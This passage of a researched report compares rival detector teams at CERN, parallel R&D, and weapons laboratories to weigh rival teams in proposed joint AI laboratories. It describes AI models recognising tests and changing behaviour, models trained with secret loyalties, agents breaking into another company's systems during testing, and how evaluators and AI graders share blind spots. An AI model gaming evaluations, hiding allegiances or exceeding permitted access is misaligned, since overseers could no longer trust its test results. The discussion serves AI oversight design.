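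CMS's next result shows how much this may matter. *Observation of an excess at the top quark pair production threshold* (August 2026) used events with one electron or muon instead of two, and compared them with a more complete calculation of ordinary top pairs. CMS again found an excess, with a significance of 6.1 sigma, but the cross-section was 5.1 ± 0.9 picobarns, 3.7 picobarns below its first value. The difference is about 2.2 times the combined error if the two errors are independent.

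CMS's two measurements differ more from each other than the first did from ATLAS's. The new calculation, the new selection or chance may each account for part of the difference. Physicists can be confident that there are more top pairs near the threshold than the older simulations predicted, because the excess appears in two detectors and in different decays. The close agreement between the first two cross-sections was weaker evidence that their values were right.

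### An unsettled anomaly

As of May 2026, physicists had not explained another disagreement with the standard model, in the decays of B mesons, which are particles that contain a bottom quark. Barter and Smith (2026), who work on the LHCb experiment, describe in *Physicists May Be on the Verge of Discovering “New Physics” at CERN* an LHCb measurement that differs from the prediction by 4 sigma. LHCb specialises in such particles, and ATLAS and CMS duplicate its work less fully than they duplicate each other's.

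The 4 sigma figure accounts for the known uncertainties in both the measurement and the theory. A second experiment of similar precision could show whether LHCb had made a mistake in its detector or analysis. But if theorists have underestimated the uncertainty in the prediction, the second experiment would find the same disagreement.

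## What a second team costs and whether rivalry speeds work

Nobody has run a collider programme with one detector and then repeated it with two, so the CERN record can't show directly how much time rivalry saved, or whether the money for a second detector would have done more good elsewhere. Studies of weapons development and biology offer some indirect evidence.

### When parallel work pays

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, asked when the US Air Force should pay several teams to work on the same problem. He wrote for RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force. He favoured parallel work when the technical advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. The sponsor pays for the early stage of several designs, learns which is most promising and drops the others.

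Suppose, for example, that each design will cost either 100 or 200 million francs to complete, with equal probability, and that the sponsor can find out which by spending 10 million on an early stage of that design. The sponsor then completes a 100 million design if there is one, and a 200 million design otherwise. With n designs, the expected total in millions is 10n + 100 + 100/2ⁿ.

| Designs started | Early stages (millions) | Expected cost of completing the cheapest (millions) | Expected total (millions) |
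|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 150 | 160 |
| 2 | 20 | 125 | 145 |
| 3 | 30 | 112.5 | 142.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 106.25 | 146.25 |

Three designs are best here. If the early stage cost 30 million instead of 10, a single design would be cheaper than two. It would also be cheaper if the two possible costs were 140 and 160 million, because choosing between two designs would then save only 5 million on average. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, simulated a "dartboard experiment" in which a few outcomes were far more valuable than the rest, and likewise found that the more each trial cost, the fewer trials were worth running.

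CERN's choice of LHC detectors fitted this model until 1993. By then it had narrowed four designs to two, but it then had both built. In the example, completing two designs costs 320 million on average, twice as much as completing one.

In RAND's description of the memorandum, one option is to develop several systems completely, test them and give the production contract to the best. That can make sense for an aircraft, because the Air Force will buy hundreds and a better choice saves money on each. Detectors have no production run, so the case for building a second one has to rest on what two finished detectors can do together.

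Two detectors record twice as much data as one in the same time, which reduces statistical errors by about 30%. The second also insures against the failure of the first. Suppose a collider and its first detector cost 4,500 million francs, and physicists value good results at the same amount. Each detector has a probability p of failing or producing results that nobody can trust. If the two fail independently, adding the second reduces the expected loss from 4,500p million francs to 4,500p² million. A second detector costing 500 million is then worth buying once p exceeds about 13%. At a third of that price, the proportion CERN paid for UA2, the threshold falls to about 4%.

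These figures are invented and leave out the value of the extra data, but they show why a cheap, limited second detector can be better value than a full one, provided it can check the results that matter most. Either kind of second detector would be worth less if it shared errors with the first.

### Races in structural biology

The best measurements of how racing affects research come from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers usually grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and fit a model to the resulting pattern. Most journals require them to deposit the structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure's quality with standard computer checks. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores to test whether scientists do worse work when they fear a rival will publish first.

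In their model, a scientist who spends longer on a project gets a better result but runs a greater risk that someone else will finish first. Important projects attract the most rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush them the most.

Hill and Stein studied 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein. They estimated a project's importance by predicting how often other papers would cite it, using facts known beforehand, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein. They measured quality by combining three scores: the resolution of the X-ray data, how well the model predicted data held back from the fitting, and the share of implausible angles in the protein chain. They measured speed as the time from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure, which leaves out the often slower work of growing the crystal.

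Important proteins might be harder to study, which could also explain why their structures are of lower quality. But controlling for the size of the molecule reduced the effect on quality by only about 10%. Hill and Stein also compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, which aim to deposit a wide range of structures and publish papers on only about a fifth of them. Quality fell more steeply with importance in the ordinary laboratories. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the decline should be equally steep in both groups. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition.

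The table compares projects at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th.

| | Ordinary laboratories | Part attributed to competition |
|---|---|---|
| Time to deposit | About 2.5 months shorter (11%) | Just over 4 months shorter (20%) |
| Quality | 0.7 standard deviations lower | 0.4 standard deviations lower |

The effect of competition on time is larger than the total difference because the structural-genomics groups spent longer on important proteins.

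In an experiment, Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists about an imaginary project. Those told they probably had no rival expected the project to take 17 months, while those told they probably had one expected it to take 11. The second group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six precautions. Researchers in other sciences, including condensed-matter physics, also said they would hurry. But fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted for this wider survey completed it, and people may behave differently in a real race.

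Competition therefore seems to speed up research but lower its quality somewhat. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to grow a new crystal and repeat the whole experiment. Assuming a cost of about $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that this extra work has cost $2.3 to $6.6 billion since 1971. Allowing for more uncertainty in the cost per structure widens the range to $1.5 to $8.8 billion.

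Treating a project as finished without a paper saved more time than racing did. The structural-genomics groups deposited their structures about a year sooner on average than ordinary laboratories, largely because they often did not write a paper.

### Speed and haste at colliders

Grannis and Montgomery describe a case at the Tevatron where a rival probably sped up a result. Physicists wanted to know how quickly a particle called the B_s meson turns into its antiparticle and back. CDF had the better tracker, so everyone expected it to win. But the DØ team realised its own data gave a lower limit on the rate and some indication of an upper limit, and published first. CDF soon published a more precise measurement, then a still better one from nearly the same data. All three papers appeared in the same volume of a journal in 2006.

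Grannis and Montgomery, both from DØ, find it plausible that DØ's paper pushed CDF to finish, but CDF might have been about to publish anyway. If they are right, the rivalry brought the result forward, but CDF published before it had got the most from its data. CDF improved the measurement within months, so the haste did little harm.

Physicists can usually repair a rushed analysis more easily than biologists can replace a poor crystal, because they still have the recorded collisions. The exception is a mistake in the trigger, because the events it rejects are never recorded.

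Hill and Stein expect scientists to rush when everyone agrees which discoveries matter and coming second carries a real penalty. For the Higgs, CERN reduced the penalty by having both teams announce together. Each scientist also gains less from being first when a paper has thousands of authors. Blinding, internal review and the 5-sigma threshold limit how far a team can lower its standards to save time.

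Junk and Lyons argue that competition can also improve the analysis, by encouraging teams to maximise sensitivity instead of significance. Sensitivity is the significance a team should expect, before looking at the data, if the signal is real. A team can raise it only by measuring better or removing more background. Observed significance can also rise because the team chose cuts that happen to favour a fluctuation. The benefit depends on blinding, because a team that has seen the data can easily confuse sensitivity with observed significance.

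These practices do less to relieve the pressure of conference deadlines, which continued after the Higgs discovery. Hill and Stein's results suggest that a host laboratory that wants careful work should reward the second team well for a good confirmation.

### Two weapons laboratories

The United States set up rival teams inside a secret state programme in 1952, when it opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. The first laboratory, at Los Alamos, New Mexico, had built the atomic bomb. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), the physicist Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. A second laboratory would also explore more designs and reduce the risk of groupthink.

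Hacker (1993), Livermore's own historian, calls the usual story of Teller's campaign partisan and incomplete in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*. He shows that the physicist Ernest Lawrence had started using the site in 1950 for a giant accelerator to make nuclear materials, and that Lawrence's young staff gained experience by measuring a nuclear test in 1951. Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, both later testified that the availability of these people had helped change their minds about a second laboratory. Starting a rival team cost less than it would have from nothing because the government already had a site and part of a staff.

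It is doubtful that rivalry sped up the hydrogen bomb, though Washington Monthly reports that historians credit the competition with doing so. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the key to the bomb's design in March 1951. Livermore opened on 2 September 1952 with what Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory* (1998) calls a modest programme, and Los Alamos exploded the first full-scale device two months later. Livermore's first designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954. The campaign for a second laboratory may have hurried Los Alamos, but Livermore's work came too late to do so.

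The evidence is better for later weapons. Livermore's designs began to succeed in 1955, and Slate's *A Nuclear Family Rivalry* traces the laboratory's reputation to Teller's promise at a 1956 Navy conference to design a hydrogen bomb small enough for a submarine's missile. The National Academies count more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War and credit them with much smaller warheads and safer explosives.

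The National Academies' committee based its conclusions partly on discussions with laboratory experts and on its members' own experience. It could not compare the two laboratories' results with those of a single laboratory given both budgets. Los Alamos had pursued two bomb designs at once during the war, so it did not need a separate institution to explore alternatives. Its scientists, who feared Germany as a rival, produced the first bombs in about two years.

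The two laboratories checked each other less than one might expect of rivals. Before 1992 each relied mainly on its own reviews and on nuclear tests, of which the United States carried out more than a thousand. They reviewed each other's work less often and less formally than they do now, and often did so after a failed test. The National Academies' best example is an X-ray laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, that Livermore developed and Los Alamos showed to be infeasible.

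*Warhead politics*, an MIT thesis on the two laboratories, describes an informal rule against duplicating each other's work. The rule suited a search for new designs, as in Nelson's model, but limited how much one laboratory could learn by repeating the other's work. Frequent tests made this limit matter less, because a bad design failed when tested. Physicists looking for a new particle have no such test, so they depend more on a second team.

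When the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, the weapons laboratories lost this check too. Los Alamos National Laboratory now says that its ties with Livermore are closer than ever and that reviewing each other's work has become more important.

A third laboratory, Sandia, makes the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, and it had to support its rival team to keep it going. Its Livermore branch designed systems that competed with those of its main site in Albuquerque but relied on Albuquerque for many components, including radars. Sandia sometimes moved work to the branch because the branch had too little to maintain its expertise.

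In the 1980s Sandia also tried a cheaper check. It set up a full-time team to assess safety and reliability, which reported to the laboratory's director and deputy director instead of the designers' managers. Such a team needs far fewer people than a second design laboratory, but it is less likely to find a better design because it examines one that others have already chosen.

### Second detectors at future colliders

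Physicists are arguing over whether to build a second detector at the Electron-Ion Collider (EIC). Two American laboratories, Brookhaven National Laboratory and Jefferson Lab, are building the collider on Long Island to study how quarks and gluons form protons and nuclei.

In early 2022 an expert panel compared three detector designs for the Electron-Ion Collider (EIC) and chose one, but suggested that the teams merge many of their ideas. The panel also found "a strong case for two complementary general-purpose detectors" (Fatemi and Radici 2023, *The 2nd Detector + IR at the EIC*). But the expected budget would barely cover the accelerator and one detector, and the project deferred approval of the second. Even for the first detector, the project covers only about 70%, according to *EIC 2nd Detector* (Deshpande 2023), and other contributors have to supply the rest.

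Merging the designs may have produced a better detector, but it also put potential rivals on one team. The EICUG Steering Committee's *Maximizing the Scientific Output of the EIC*, written for the collider's users after a 2021 meeting, warns that outsiders would be sceptical of discoveries from a single experiment.

Grannis and Montgomery wrote their paper on the motivation for two detectors after Montgomery spoke at a workshop on the EIC's second detector. The organisers had asked him to "consolidate or amplify the case" for it, so the paper openly argues for one side. Its examples from the Tevatron are still useful evidence.

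In one case, CDF reported that about 12% of the muons in a study seemed to start more than 1.5 centimetres from the collision point, too far to explain easily. DØ looked for these "ghost muons" and found 0.4 ± 0.6%. In another, CDF saw more high-energy jets than theory predicted, a possible sign that quarks have parts. DØ's more precise measurement contradicted this.

The two teams could also find things together that neither could find alone. One way of producing single top quarks was so rare that neither team had enough evidence to claim it until they combined their data.

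A second detector did not settle every dispute. DØ reported a particle made of four quarks at 5,568 MeV, with a significance of 6.7 sigma. CDF, LHCb, CMS and ATLAS failed to find it. Grannis and Montgomery suggest that DØ's wider muon coverage or the different conditions at the LHC might explain the disagreement, which remains unresolved.

They conclude that a second experiment brought a large benefit in every case they examined, but they did not compare that benefit with the cost. The same money might have paid for a better first detector, a longer run or a separate team to reanalyse the data. A better first detector would still lack an independent check, but a longer run could expose a chance fluctuation, as it did for ALEPH's four-jet events.

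In *A second detector for the EIC*, Nadel-Turonski (2025) was still arguing for a second detector in February 2025. He argued that construction is a one-time cost and that a second detector adds little to the cost of operating the collider. That is reasonable for the accelerator, which has to run anyway, but the second detector also needs its own maintenance, computing and physicists every year.

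Nadel-Turonski also pointed out that DØ started seven years after CDF but contributed about as much to the Tevatron's science. Delaying the EIC's second detector would allow time to find money and use newer technology. Grannis and Montgomery accept these advantages but want the two detectors to run together for much of the collider's life. Until the second one starts, no rival on the same machine can check the first detector's results.

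The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) describes a larger successor to the LHC that CERN is considering. It would begin as an electron–positron collider with four collision points, so it could have four detectors, as LEP did. Four identical detectors would collect as much data in one year as a single detector would in four years, which matters because the accelerator and tunnel are so expensive. But all four would share any error in the beam energy, as LEP's detectors did.

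Detectors at a linear collider would take turns, so a second one would add no collisions. The case for building it is mainly that the two could check each other's results. Grannis and Montgomery cite a 2005 study of the proposed International Linear Collider that still favoured building two.

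## 2017–2026: What proposals for a joint AI laboratory say about rival teams

The plans for a "CERN for AI" discussed below would follow CERN in pooling money, equipment and people. None proposes two separate teams that pursue the same goal and check each other's results, as ATLAS and CMS do. Some would create several teams with different jobs, and one would allow rival teams but not require them.

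GCSP's *CERN for AI*, an announcement for a debate in Geneva, credits the psychologist Gary Marcus with first proposing the idea publicly, at a conference in the city in 2017. CLAIRE's *CERN for AI*, a page by a network of European AI researchers, lists an OECD Forum article from January 2018 and India's national AI strategy from June 2018 among the early texts on the subject.

### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

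RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found "numerous overlapping and competing descriptions" of such a body and sorted them into five concepts. A student project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, says it is unclear whether the aim is to make AI safer or more capable. The idea commonly has four broad meanings, and a second team would have a different job under each.

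Some advocates want countries and companies to build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, together. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage describes a single civilian project that would pool their resources and could be spread over several sites. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other company agreed to one. According to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), he replied "I think so" and said he had always dreamed that developers would collaborate "in a scientific way" as AGI approached. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.

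Others want a public research laboratory. The European Commission's scientific advisers recommended a "European Distributed Institute for AI in Science" to give academics the computing power and data they lack. Science|Business reports that critics found the proposal too narrow and too spread out. But the institute would serve many research groups with their own employers, as CERN does, and so would resemble CERN more than a single development team would. These groups could repeat each other's work without anyone setting them up as rivals.

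A third meaning is a safety institute. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy think tank, discusses a CERN-like body to coordinate international research on AI safety. A second team at such a body might repeat safety tests, but it would not need to build a frontier model.

The fourth meaning is European industrial policy. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said she wanted to repeat CERN's success and announced investment in "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI. A Commission spokeswoman later told Swissinfo that the reference to CERN was symbolic (*Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*). *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion article in Science|Business, argues that these initiatives fall far short of what Europe needs. A data centre rents computing power to many customers, so it has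 no single result for a second team to check.

### One builder for frontier models

Whether to have rival teams matters most for a joint laboratory that builds AI models, because such a laboratory might replace several competing companies. Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, describes a "CERN for AI" that would bring together in one facility all frontier training runs (the long computations that produce the most advanced models). A separate international agency would supervise the facility and verify that countries kept to agreed limits on computing power. These would be its main tasks, so it would be an inspector rather than a rival team.

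Legal Priorities Project's *International AI Institutions*, a review of such ideas, lists a proposed AGI consortium called MAGIC among more than half a dozen schemes for joint research. Its supporters want a worldwide ban on anyone else training models above a set amount of computing power. They argue that a joint laboratory should remove the danger of competition, and that MAGIC could make its work safe and secure because it would face no competitive pressure.

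Computing power is another reason to have a single builder. *Building CERN for AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), gives an example from 2025. The European Union capped computing investment at €400 million for each of its "AI factories", enough for about 5,000 of the best chips, while companies such as OpenAI were building clusters of more than 100,000. At the same price per chip, 100,000 chips would cost €8 billion. ATLAS and CMS don't have to divide the LHC's collisions between them, but if a joint laboratory divided its chips equally between two teams, neither could train a model as large as one team could with all the chips.

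The most detailed of these plans is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. The plan includes a draft treaty and is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran communications satellites. A coalition of countries led by the United States would own the AI models and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The coalition would contract "one or more companies", such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the models.

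With two contractors, this would resemble the division of roles between CERN and its collaborations. But the plan doesn't explain why the project might use more than one company, or specify whether several would do the same work. The draft treaty lists "which lab to contract AGI development to" among the major decisions, which suggests there would be only one.

Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding countries. With 52% of the votes, the United States could block a second contractor but could not impose one on the other members.

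A second contractor could also be very expensive. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and thinks governments might struggle to put that much into one project. Two contractors attempting runs of that size would need twice as much. By contrast, ATLAS and CMS share one accelerator, so CERN did not have to pay for a second.

The plan would also remove most competition from outside. Member countries would need the project's permission to train a model using more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations of computation, and would have to accept oversight to verify that the model could not do much to automate AI research. Forethought wants the project to have a temporary monopoly so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it.

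If the project hired only one company, nobody outside that company would have comparable models or recent experience building them. The LHC has the same replication problem, which a second detector eases. A monopoly therefore strengthens the case for two teams inside the project, even though supporters of a monopoly want it partly to end competition.

The plan's most specific safeguards are about who controls the project. The leaders of every founding country would have kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, each country would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These measures could stop the United States from seizing the project, but they would not reveal a mistake in how a contractor trained or tested a model.

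### Several teams with different jobs

CFG's plan draws on ARPA, the American defence research agency (now DARPA) that created the forerunner of the internet. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund ambitious projects lasting five to seven years. Each programme would follow one of two tracks. In one, directors would coordinate universities and companies across Europe. In the other, teams would work together inside the institution, often under tight security. The choice of track would depend on the sensitivity of the work and the kind of problem, so the two tracks would not be rivals.

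CFG wants "multiple bold bets on different approaches", the kind of parallel work Nelson recommended to the US Air Force. It would consider the institution a success even if only about 10% of its programmes met their goals. Two programmes might work on the same problem, but CFG does not ask them to test each other's answers.

Some of CFG's proposed rules would make rivalry harder. "Systems engineers" would connect the programmes with one another and with practical needs. Staff would share information by default, and hiding it without a clear security reason could be grounds for ending a programme. A laboratory with these rules would have to make an exception for rival teams, which would need to keep unpublished results from each other, as ATLAS and CMS do. The rules have a good purpose, since secrecy can hide failures from managers and the public.

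CFG's proposal relies on expert boards to check the institution's work. One would watch whether the institution kept to its mission, and another would advise on building and releasing larger models. Both would report to a board of national representatives. CFG acknowledges that outside experts can give useful advice only if they can see enough of what the institution is doing.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a project run by the US government rather than by several countries. She takes no position on whether the government should start one. She recommends a separate team for each approach to AI safety, because nobody knows which will work. The teams would meet regularly to discuss their results and could merge if one approach looked especially promising. Separate teams spread the risk of failure, but they are poor independent checks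 on each other if they share results as they go.

Her main checks come from people who do not build the models. An internal audit team would look for weaknesses in the project's safety methods. She suggests modelling it on a team at Anthropic that tries to show how the company's own methods could fail. A second team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each stage of a model's development. It would be separate from the people who decide what to do about the risk, so that their hopes and deadlines would not distort the estimate.

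Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 1983 report by the US National Research Council that called for a clear distinction between assessing risks and managing them, but did not recommend separate staff because that might hinder communication. She thinks the stakes of AGI justify separate teams, and suggests weekly meetings to keep them informed. ATLAS and CMS communicate much less than that while their analyses are under way.

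Like Sandia's safety team of the 1980s, the audit team would be a cheaper but more limited check than a second team of builders. It might also be hard to staff. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that few people know both AI and auditing, and that the project might have absorbed most employees of the AI companies. She therefore suggests recruiting experts for the project's oversight board from independent organisations such as METR, which tests AI models. None of her seven safety features is a second team building the same system.

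She sees one advantage in a single project, which is that it could adopt one set of limits at which work must stop, without the risk that a less careful competitor would ignore them. This advantage doesn't depend on having only one team, because the board could impose the same limits on two. Rival collaborations already work to the same 5-sigma threshold.

The table compares the three plans that describe the inside of a laboratory in most detail.

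| | CFG | Hastings-Woodhouse | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | EU and nearby countries, with partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada | US government | Nine founding countries, including the US |
| How the work is divided | Outside networks and in-house teams | One team for each approach to safety | One or more companies under contract |
| Who has the final say | Board of national representatives | Expert board on technical safety | Member countries, voting by their share of the investment |
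| Who checks the work | Two expert boards | Audit team, risk-monitoring team and the board | Not specified in detail; the models must pass extensive tests |
| Rival teams | Not proposed | Not proposed | Possible, but not required |

### Competition inside and outside a single project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) comes closer to the question of rivalry, although it compares one project with several and does not propose a pair of rival teams. It acknowledges that a single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but points out that teams inside the project could still race each other and that regulation could restrain separate companies. Merging the companies might therefore reduce racing less than supporters of a merger expect.

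Competition can also encourage safer work. Forethought suggests that competitors have a reason to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research in order to look more responsible. They also have a reason to build safer products if customers want them and can tell which products are safer. Nobody knows whether these benefits outweigh the pressure to cut corners. Hill and Stein's study of protein structures suggests that the pressure is real, but the scientists they studied were mainly competing to publish first and had little to gain from finding a rival's mistakes.

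The strongest argument for keeping more than one project is that a single project would leave fewer people with both the technical knowledge and the incentive to expose malpractice. Forethought is especially worried about "secret loyalties", where someone trains a model to serve a particular person or group without others knowing. Independent experts would be more likely to discover this. Two separate teams inside a joint laboratory might preserve some of that independent expertise, if each could examine the other's models well enough. But if both answered to the same leaders, they might find it hard to expose something the leaders wanted hidden.

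Security is an argument for a single project. Several projects have more security systems that could fail and perhaps more models to protect. A joint laboratory with two teams would have some of the same weakness, because a spy could steal the weights from whichever team guarded them less well. Forethought doesn't consider the security argument decisive, because a single project would be a more tempting target and governments could help several projects protect themselves.

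In an earlier paper, Forethought concludes that the overall effect of centralising is very unclear, but guesses that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power. Forethought's 2026 plan is more favourable to a joint project. The two papers are partly compatible, because the 2026 plan gives several countries a share of control and still lists the abuse of power and reduced innovation among the risks of replacing private companies.

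The earlier paper also suggests a compromise. A central project could do only the first, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests, then share models close to the best available with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access. More people outside the project would then understand its models. This arrangement would be a weaker safeguard than separate development, because every company would start from the same trained model and could have the same hidden fault.

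Forethought warns that any checks built into a single project would be a matter of policy and easier to abandon than competition between independent companies. This would apply to rival teams too, since a director who paid for both could merge them when money ran short or close the one that kept finding problems. CERN has less power to do this to ATLAS and CMS because most of their money and staff come from outside. A joint AI laboratory that wanted lasting rivals would probably need to give them separate employers and funders, which none of these plans requires.

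## What two rival teams could verify inside a joint AI laboratory

Even if a joint AI laboratory set up two lasting rival teams, they could not check each other in quite the way ATLAS and CMS do. The Higgs boson has one mass, so if the two collaborations measure clearly different values, at least one has made a mistake. Each AI team would build its own model, and one model could be safe and the other dangerous without either team having measured anything wrongly. A good result for one model therefore would not confirm that the other is safe.

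Mistakes could also do more harm in an AI laboratory than at CERN. Physicists mainly lost time when UA1's claim of a top quark at 40 GeV turned out to be false. Retracting a report on an AI model would not undo what the model had already done. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development. CERN could wait for both teams to finish before it announced the Higgs, but a rival AI team would have to start checking while the model was still in training.

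Unlike particles, AI models may recognise a test and change their behaviour, which is another problem that Apollo Research lists. If a model behaved well only because it recognised both teams' tests, both teams would mistakenly report good behaviour.

AI teams have the advantage that a laboratory can save copies of a model throughout its training, so a second team can later run the same test on the same copy. The LHC's triggers, by contrast, permanently discard most collisions.

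| | ATLAS and CMS | Two AI teams |
|---|---|---|
| What they study | The same particles | Two different models, unless the laboratory gives both teams the same one |
| Effect of a mistake | A false claim, which the team can retract | Possible harm before anyone notices |
| Reaction to tests | None | The model may recognise them |
| Repeating a measurement | Only with recorded or new collisions | Possible on any saved copy |
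| Shared inputs | Accelerator, theory, simulation programs | Training data, published methods, standard tests, AI models used as graders |
| Standard for a claim | 5 sigma | None generally agreed |

### Builders and evaluators

A laboratory could have two teams build models, have two teams evaluate one model, or have one team build and an outside organisation evaluate.

Two teams that build their own models could check each other's claims about training methods. Suppose one team reports that a new method makes models less likely to deceive users. This claim is about training in general, so it becomes more credible if the other team gets the same result on its own model. But that would not show that either team had applied the method properly to its next model.

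Two teams evaluating one model are more like ATLAS and CMS, because both teams study the same thing. At CERN, a second detector was most useful for exposing false discoveries, but a second evaluation team would mainly guard against missed faults, by searching where its rival did not. Missing a fault is the worse mistake for evaluators, because if one of them claims to have made a model do something dangerous, anyone with the same copy can try to repeat the demonstration.

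Two teams that search separately can also estimate how many faults both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the faults that the first team found. If it has also found half of all the faults, the total is about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. This works only if the searches are independent. If both teams look in the same places, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low.

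An outside evaluator costs the least because nobody has to pay for a second model or a second full evaluation. But the evaluator sees only what the builder allows, and usually has no comparable model of its own.

### Programs that failed together

The value of each check depends on whether the two groups make different mistakes. Software engineers faced this question decades ago, when they hoped to make critical systems reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority output. The method relied on the programs failing independently.

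In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to analyse radar data, evaluate 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the 241 outputs from each test with those of a carefully checked reference program.

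Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures had been independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

The results for pairs of programs matter most for two rival teams. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and a California program failed all of them too. If their failures had been unrelated, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. Many other pairs never failed on the same test. Two separate teams may therefore check each other very well or hardly at all, and we can't tell which just from knowing that they work at different institutions.

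Some of the shared mistakes came from geometry. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which other researchers had tested in an earlier project. They estimated that about half the faults involved two or more programs.

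The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not apply to other programs. Some supporters of the voting method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing it.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The study used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the first 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains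 them. There were 158 pairs of programs from different coding tools in which both programs had failures, and in 87 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same tests.

Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one bad program accounted for more than half of all individual failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it.

Two teams that disagree cannot settle the matter by majority vote, but they can still be useful if the system responds safely to disagreement. Knight and Leveson describe railway signals in Sweden that turned red whenever two programs gave different answers. An Airbus A310 disconnected its automatic control of the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces on its wings, if two programs differed by more than a set amount. A joint AI laboratory would need a similar rule, such as pausing a training run until the teams had explained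 their disagreement.

A laboratory could plant known faults in test models to estimate how often its teams miss the same common ones, but it could not do this for very rare faults. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence when programs must be extremely reliable. For example, to confirm that two teams both miss only one dangerous fault in a million, the laboratory would have to test them on millions of faults.

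### Errors that AI models share

Both teams would probably use AI models to write tests and grade answers. Their staff could work in separate buildings and still rely on models with the same weaknesses.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues used existing results from two sets of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

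| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models chose wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two.

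Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. A team that graded its rival's model this way could miss the mistakes that both models make.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge which of two answers is better. On one standard test, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 between two of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a freely available one was only 0.07.

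If two graders each miss a fraction p of faults, and their errors have a correlation of r, both will miss a fraction p² + rp(1 − p) of faults. If each misses 10%, both will miss 1% when their errors are independent, 1.6% when the correlation is 0.07, and about 4.8% when it is 0.42. A somewhat weaker second grader could therefore be the better choice if its errors are different enough from the first grader's.

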